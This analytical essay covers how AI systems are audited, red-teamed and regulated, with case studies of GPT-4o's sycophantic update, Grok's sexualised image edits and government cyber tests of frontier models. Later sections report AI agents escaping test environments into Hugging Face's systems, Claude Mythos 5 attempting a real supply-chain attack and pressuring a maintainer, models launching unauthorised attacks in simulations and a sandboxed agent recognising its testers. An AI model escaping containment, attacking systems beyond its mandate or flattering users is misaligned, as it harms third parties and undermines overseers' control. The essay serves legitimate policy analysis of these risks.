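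However, the lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. Extra access made them worse on some kinds of lie, which suggests that deep access is a poor substitute for testing for the right harm.

Goyal and colleagues used very small programs for the first two tasks and a ready-made set of lies for the third, so their figures can't serve as a legal standard. The figures do support changing how laws describe audits. A rule that grants "access" but allows only ten queries a day could leave an auditor unable to measure a simple difference between groups.

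### What companies fear

Companies resist outside access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. These worries have some basis, since researchers have shown that people who can only query a model may be able to work out features of its design, extract text from its training data or train a rival model on its answers. Publishing a fault before the developer has fixed it can also help criminals.

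One compromise is to let evaluators work inside the company, where they can see more information but take less of it out, though the company may then control the inquiry. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Each restriction may have had a reason, but together they gave OpenAI a lot of control over what the public could learn.

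Amsterdam used another compromise, in which city staff ran the journalists' tests on the welfare records. This protects personal data without limiting the questions outsiders can ask, but Goyal and colleagues' second task shows how hard it would be for them to detect a dishonest answer.

### Testing without permission

Many testers have no agreement with the company. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who describe an eating disorder. She has to send hundreds of messages that look like misuse. The company's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, and its automatic systems may close her account before she finishes. In the United States she might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Even if no company ever sued, a cautious university lawyer could tell her to drop the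 project.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Both promises are needed, since a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still can't finish her study without an account. Criminals might call themselves researchers, but a company could address this by making protection depend on conduct, such as whether the tester reported the fault promptly and left other users' data alone. It would still be difficult to distinguish a tester from an attacker while the messages were arriving, so a quick appeal against suspension matters as much as the promises.

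A company's promise can't protect a tester when the test itself is a crime. To find out whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children, a tester might have to create one, which is illegal in Britain whatever the motive. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests, so that they could check a model's safeguards before anyone could misuse it. This is a good solution because nobody should have to discover this harm through use, and it keeps the number of testers small. But the amendment would allow testing without requiring it, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that developers should have to test.

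### Getting a report to someone who can act

A tester who finds a fault may not know where to report it. Companies often have a channel for security flaws, such as one that exposes passwords, but that channel may not suit a report that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish. A fault may also affect several companies' models, or dozens of products built on one model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for three changes. Testers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security flaws, and would protect the people who send them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it concerns. These proposals borrow from software security, where people have long coordinated the disclosure of flaws.

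A standard report format would address several weaknesses of the public events. If each report records the exact version of the model, the steps taken, how many attempts were made and how many made the model fail, another person can repeat the test and see whether a fix worked. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so "7 failures in 50 attempts" is much more useful than a screenshot. Companies would need staff to sort the reports, and a large bounty could overwhelm them with duplicates and trivial complaints.

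None of these proposals alone requires a company to fix anything. Twitter chose to hold its contest, and the companies at DEF CON chose to lend their models. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii didn't volunteer, but they improved their programs while facing bad publicity and competition from one another. That pressure is weaker when the fault is hard to explain in a headline or the people it harms aren't customers. A regulator could require developers to answer serious flaw reports by a deadline. A developer could still disagree with the tester and do nothing, but it would have to give its reasons on the record.

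## Chatbot harms found after release

Ordinary use revealed two of the best-known chatbot faults within days, without anyone offering a bounty for them. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people, and in late December Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began editing photographs to undress strangers when users asked.

### The update that flattered people

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT that it had launched a year earlier. The update of 25 April made the model more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at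 about 500 million.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

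Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins 0.775 to 0.675 if ratings count for a quarter of the total, but the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.65 if they count for half.

### What the tests showed

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model with fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Expert testers also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares a new version with the current one.

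Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Like the product teams at the audio-streaming company, the staff could name the harm but had no agreed measure of it that could stop a launch.

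OpenAI therefore had to weigh encouraging test results against a few experts' unease, and it went with the test results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, objecting that the company had trusted automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model. A vague feeling is a good reason to spend another day finding out what is wrong, even though it is weak evidence and a company that blocked every update somebody disliked would release very few.

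The testers could have shown the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model consistently praised the plan more when the user claimed to have written it, it was flattering the user. The matched-résumé test uses the same method, and anyone with an account could have used it here.

### A trial that rewarded the fault

OpenAI judges its A/B tests by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers, and how they use the product. It had also just used thumbs ratings to train the model it was testing. The test therefore partly measured whether this training had made users like the model more. They did like it more, but the test couldn't show whether the change was good for anyone.

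A bigger trial would not have helped, because users were counting the model's flattery as a success. Suppose 60% of users prefer the flattering version in a direct comparison. With 100 users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the company might hesitate. With 10,000, it runs from 59% to 61%, and the company can be nearly certain that users prefer the worse model. Testing with more users makes rare failures easier to find, but only if someone counts them as failures.

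In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Doctors face a similar problem when patients with a cold ask for antibiotics, because the pills may please patients without making them healthier. In a better trial, testers would ask users a few weeks later whether they regretted a decision they had discussed with the chatbot, or have people outside the conversation judge the advice.

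### Withdrawal and new checks

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and, in one widely shared case, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI monitored the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

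The correction was fast, but it depended on the flattery being absurd enough for people to share. A model that praised everyone's plans only slightly too much could have kept its good ratings for months. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had no particular reason to compare the new version with the old one.

The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, and to publish known limitations with even minor updates.

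The first two changes address the failure directly. Early trials by volunteers are less promising, since the volunteers probably like chatbots and may like being flattered by one. The trials will help only if OpenAI asks volunteers a better question than whether they enjoyed the new version. OpenAI also still decides whether a tester's concern is serious enough to delay a release.

### Emotional reliance and distress

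OpenAI said after the rollback that it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, its paper *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates imply roughly 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, though the groups may overlap.

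These figures come from the company's own definitions and detection methods, and small errors matter when a condition is rare. If 0.10% of users showed a sign, and the method found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the measured rate would be 0.15%, and a third of the people counted would have been flagged by mistake.

The rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

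In a trial shortly before the April update, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

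User attachment can make a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protests suggest that users won't always welcome a correction, even one made for their benefit. They don't prove that the model had harmed these users, since people also protest the loss of harmless things.

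Several lawsuits blame OpenAI's chatbot for deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the model to market. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, with claims about suicides and delusions. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot's answers caused the harm.

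Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so the update could not have contributed to his death. If his parents are right, the danger was already present in the version users had before the update, and restoring an earlier version did not remove it.

### Grok's public image editor

Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has been part of X since December 2024. Users can summon it in a public conversation, where its answers appear. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. According to The Independent, they used it to edit images of people by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis and placing them in sexual positions.

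Making such an image used to require finding a suitable program, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok turned these four steps into one. The photograph was often already on X, and Grok published the result in the same conversation, where the person depicted and her acquaintances could see it.

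The misuse was foreseeable because it had already happened. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. TechSpot notes that xAI also added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. A tester could have checked for the problem in a minute, using a photograph of a consenting adult colleague.

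Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. Fewer people could then misuse it, but Futurism (2026) reports that subscribers could still undress people in images and that Grok's website still produced such images for free. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on editing photographs of real people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in images afterwards.

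### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the most widely quoted estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had generated over 11 days and used an AI program to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which is equivalent to about 3 million of the full 4.6 million. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the 4.6 million images sexualised children.

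The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate, counting only sexualised images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud analysed images from an overlapping period and counted people in minimal clothing. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks counted images that appeared to be non-consensual and found far fewer.

| Estimate | Period | What was counted | Result |
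|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of about 20,000 images |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Apparently non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute in the images it observed |

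Sampling error can't explain these differences. With 20,000 images, it would typically shift CCDH's total by no more than about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images, but sampling error would still leave it between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. The definitions matter much more. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so its total can include an adult who edited her own photograph. It is therefore wrong to describe all 3 million as non-consensual, although even a small fraction would mean many victims.

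### After the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, more than a month after X had tightened its restrictions. They found 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image they could still examine. An AI model marked 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding these 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

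This 3% isn't directly comparable with CCDH's 65%, so it doesn't show that X had solved nearly all of the problem. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests involving real people, a much narrower category than sexualised images in general. They also couldn't see private use of the Grok app, and they excluded images that users or moderators had already deleted. The restrictions probably helped, but nobody has published a count that used the same definition before and after. The later figures do show that the problem continued, at about 41 confirmed cases a day in the sample alone.

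Of the 839 users who obtained such images, 170 did so more than once. These repeat offenders were responsible for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20%. X could therefore have prevented a good part of the abuse by suspending repeat offenders, without improving the model. It would still have needed better safeguards to stop the other 669 users, who had one case each.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

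Courts have not yet settled whether users or companies are responsible for harmful chatbot output. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse images. xAI is also defending itself against lawsuits that seek to hold it responsible for what its chatbot makes. Both sides' claims are allegations, and both could be partly right, since punishing a user doesn't excuse a company that left out an obvious safeguard.

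### The assessment due before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the *systemic risks* of their services at least once a year and take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to children and to people's physical or mental well-being. A platform must also assess the risks before it adds a function likely to have a critical impact on them. The platform carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need the European Commission's approval before launch.

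In a risk assessment of Grok's image editor, X could easily have predicted that users would ask it to undress women and children, as some already had, and that people could copy the images before anyone removed them. The obvious precaution was to make the editor refuse sexualised edits of real people and to test those refusals before launch. Developers could run these tests on photographs of consenting adults. Tests involving images of children need the kind of legal authorisation that Britain proposed.

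Public information does not establish whether X made the extra assessment. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, partly to find out whether X had carried it out and submitted it before deploying Grok's functions, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Opening the investigation did not mean the Commission had found that X failed to do so.

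Suzanne Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the law required X to include Grok because it was part of X's service or closely connected to it. Her findings don't rule out a separate assessment that X sent to the Commission and never published.

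Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the team may not have had enough time to act on a thorough assessment.

### What the regulators have done

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, acted first, opening an investigation into X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to prevent people from seeing it. Ofcom was examining, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

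By 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found a separate fault, which in certain circumstances let accounts without age checks reach pornography. X fixed it, and Ofcom decided to concentrate on X's duties over illegal content, setting aside the children's duties without making a finding on them. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images.

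The Commission had announced no finding on Grok by early December. According to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), it accepted X's proposed remedies in July in a separate case that had led to a €120 million fine, but those remedies did not concern Grok.

The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Grok case took as long, preliminary findings would arrive around late summer 2028. A final decision could then bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

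The EU has also added a more direct rule. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold to generate such material and those put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one. The objection is fair in X's case, but the new ban applies to AI systems themselves, so it should also reach apps outside large platforms.

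### Discovery did not repair the harm

The two cases called for different precautions. OpenAI tested its update but missed a subtle change because it had no measure of sycophancy and trusted users' approval. A form about malicious users could easily have missed it too. Grok's problem was obvious enough to identify in a simple written assessment, and a short test could have confirmed it.

The GPT-4o and Grok cases also differ in what withdrawal could achieve. Restoring the old GPT-4o stopped the new version's flattery but couldn't reverse any decisions people had already made on the new version's advice. Removing Grok's editor would have stopped new images but left existing copies on strangers' phones. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which interviewees described isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress. They also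 cite an earlier audit in which reports to X about non-consensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

The public recognised Grok's fault within days, but even a quick response would have come too late for many people. At the average rate CCDH reported, about 190 sexualised images a minute, an hour's delay would mean more than 11,000 images. A staged release to 1% of users would have limited the 11-day total to about 30,000 images, if those users had behaved like the rest. Testing the editor on photographs of consenting colleagues could have revealed the fault before it harmed anyone.

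## Government testing of the most capable models

People found out what Grok's image editor would do by using it to abuse others. Finding out this way would do far more harm with a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Companies and governments call the most capable general-purpose models *frontier models*.

Public testing works badly for these dangers, partly because a tester can create the danger by finding it. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising a foolish plan is harmless, but a working attack on a power company's software is dangerous as soon as it exists, and a tester who publishes one gives it to every reader. Criminals who get the same help have no reason to report it. Their victims may notice a break-in without learning that a model planned it, and by then the attackers may have shut down a hospital's computers.

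A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds that further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that it can't predict from this comparison whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed models' abilities.

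Wide use still reveals problems that testers miss. CFG's examples include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats after its release. User reports are therefore worth collecting, but it is still better for testers to find a dangerous capability, such as the ability to attack a water supply, before users do.

### The British and American institutes

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's science department. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, focusing on cyberattacks and on chemistry and biology that someone could misuse. It also tests whether models can escape from a *sandbox* (a closed-off computer environment), copy themselves or sabotage safety research, and whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It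 has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block a release.

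Voluntary testing can give testers deeper access than most outside auditors get, because a company that trusts them may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. But the company chooses when to hand it over and how long the testers may keep it, and it can release the model regardless of what they find.

CAISI has also had a difficult year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has a new name (CAISSI, for "super intelligence"), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings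 to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Hospitals and foreign governments can't use secret test results to decide how to protect themselves, even if those results help the company fix its model.

The White House has a second arrangement, based on a June 2026 executive order. The order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August. The framework for carrying it out is voluntary, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies don't dare to release a model that officials dislike. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the administration had not published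 the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it restricts sharing them with other governments. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model in November, so the framework evidently doesn't prevent all such sharing.

Auditors are due to join the government testers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor whom the company hires and can replace has an incentive to be lenient, and New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that someone should also check the auditors' work.

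### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the result of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to see whether a model could break in without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately planted for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

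AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

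Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even at that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, whereas staff at a real company would have time to notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is therefore right that the result doesn't mean a user of the public version can have it break into a real company's network.

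The main reason for that caution is that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The test measured how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed. The evidence so far on how often safeguards fail is not reassuring. In Gray Swan's contest, members of the public got every model to produce every forbidden behaviour, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems.

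Between 10 and 13 November the institute ran its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, using a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the public learned the test result about two weeks later. OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cyberattacks at launch. It applies that label to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. The government test thus confirmed a serious danger, but the decision to release the model was OpenAI's. The company released it anyway, relying on its safeguards, which may have been reasonable.

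Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can become less useful. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now succeed every time, so testers can tell whether the next one is more dangerous only by how fast and cheaply it gets into the network. Time limits also affect the results. A 24-hour limit on each attempt would have made GPT-6 Astra look much safer than it was, because at least six of its 11 successes would have counted as failures.

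### Project Glasswing

A company can also release a dangerous model to only a few chosen users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

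AISI's own test supported the decision to be careful. The test used The Last Ones, an older, weakly defended simulated network that can be taken over in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Restricted release suits software because defenders can use the model for the same task as attackers, and a repaired weakness stays repaired. It gives defenders a short head start. Seven months later OpenAI was selling a model that, with its safeguards off, got through a harder network every time. After a weakness is found, somebody also has to write the repair and every user has to install it. A hospital running ten-year-old software could still be exposed long after the maker has fixed the fault in a newer version.

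Giving selected users early access has other limits. The company chooses who gets it, and a small charity or a foreign water company may not be on the list. The chosen users are also not trying to misuse the model, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if the public had it. A staged release to a random 1% of users would show more about misuse, but would give the model to some people who want to misuse it. Restricted access would also do much less to protect against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a software company can send out an update in days, while a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer to develop and give to everyone.

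### Dangers that begin before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. Unlike a car that fails its crash test and stays in the factory, a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. METR describes three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or while staff are using it.

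The risk of theft is the hardest to remove. A company can cut off staff who misuse a model and stop an agent that misbehaves. But once a model's weights exist, somebody can copy them, even if the company never runs the model again. CFG points out that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in this way.

A government test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other programs rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI disclosed the incident and reported that no harm resulted. When AISI later repeated the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

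Testing dangerous models more thoroughly can also make the tests riskier. To learn what a model can do, testers need it without safeguards and in realistic surroundings, where it can also do the most damage. Simulation removes some of the risk. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, a finding that required no real victim. But a model may recognise that it is in a simulation. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent inside a sandbox correctly identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

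OpenAI has also had trouble with containment. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and later, in September, a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains them with no live internet connection and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The pause shows that a company can stop work on an unreleased model when it sees a problem. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and an agency that reviewed only finished products would have had no part in it.

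METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, to secure its weights before training a more powerful one, to monitor internal use, and to publish their policies for doing so. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, since outsiders can't otherwise know whether a company is following its policies. METR considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient.

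CFG goes further and would have governments decide which systems are too risky to build. To do that, someone would have to predict a model's abilities before it exists. METR also recommends forecasting, and it is worth attempting, but AISI's specialists had just spent five months building a network that they expected to last when two models beat it at once. A forecast that poor is a weak basis for a ban but a better one for securing the weights early, because that precaution does much less harm if the forecast is wrong.

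### Could government license these models as it licenses drugs?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the idea that a government agency should approve frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage.

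Testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can insist on good tests, and a company that needs approval has reason to run more of them than it otherwise would. A drug company also has reason not to mislead the agency about one product because it expects to need approval for the next. AISI and CAISI can test models but cannot refuse them approval, which makes it harder for them to insist on anything.

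Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the system would fit frontier models, partly because it isn't clear what the product is. Every patient who takes a drug gets the same molecule, but a customer can change what a model can do by training it further or connecting it to new tools. If an agency had licensed GPT-6 Astra, it would be unclear whether the licence covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the same network for less than half the cost. If every small change needs approval, the agency will get more applications than it can handle. If only large changes need it, someone has to define "large" before knowing what a change will do.

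They also argue that the harms are too uncertain. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it. There may be no basis for assigning probabilities to an AI model's worst effects, and some may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

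The number of people involved also makes oversight difficult. A few large companies train most frontier models, but thousands of others build products on them, often without the expertise or access to test them properly. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers may start training such models too, and some will be in countries with no testing rules. An agency would need enough staff to keep track of them all. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and it has no comparable workforce overseeing AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise. By 2013, makers of new drugs approved in 2008 had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to carry out.

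Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In 1906 the American government could inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but it couldn't block them before they went on sale. It gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that a drug works. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports. Frontier training also takes huge data centres, so an agency could find the largest developers by locating those centres. And strict rules don't always drive an industry to laxer countries, since Europe's drug rules moved towards America's.

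Some of their objections have also weakened since 2024, at least for cyberattacks. An agency can now establish, for example, whether a model can take over a well-defended network, how often and at what price. The tests use a simulated network as a stand-in for real attacks, much as drug regulators approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Nobody has yet shown how well success in a simulation predicts damage in a real attack. The objection about uncertain harms remains strong for models that act against their makers' wishes, which surprised even the testers.

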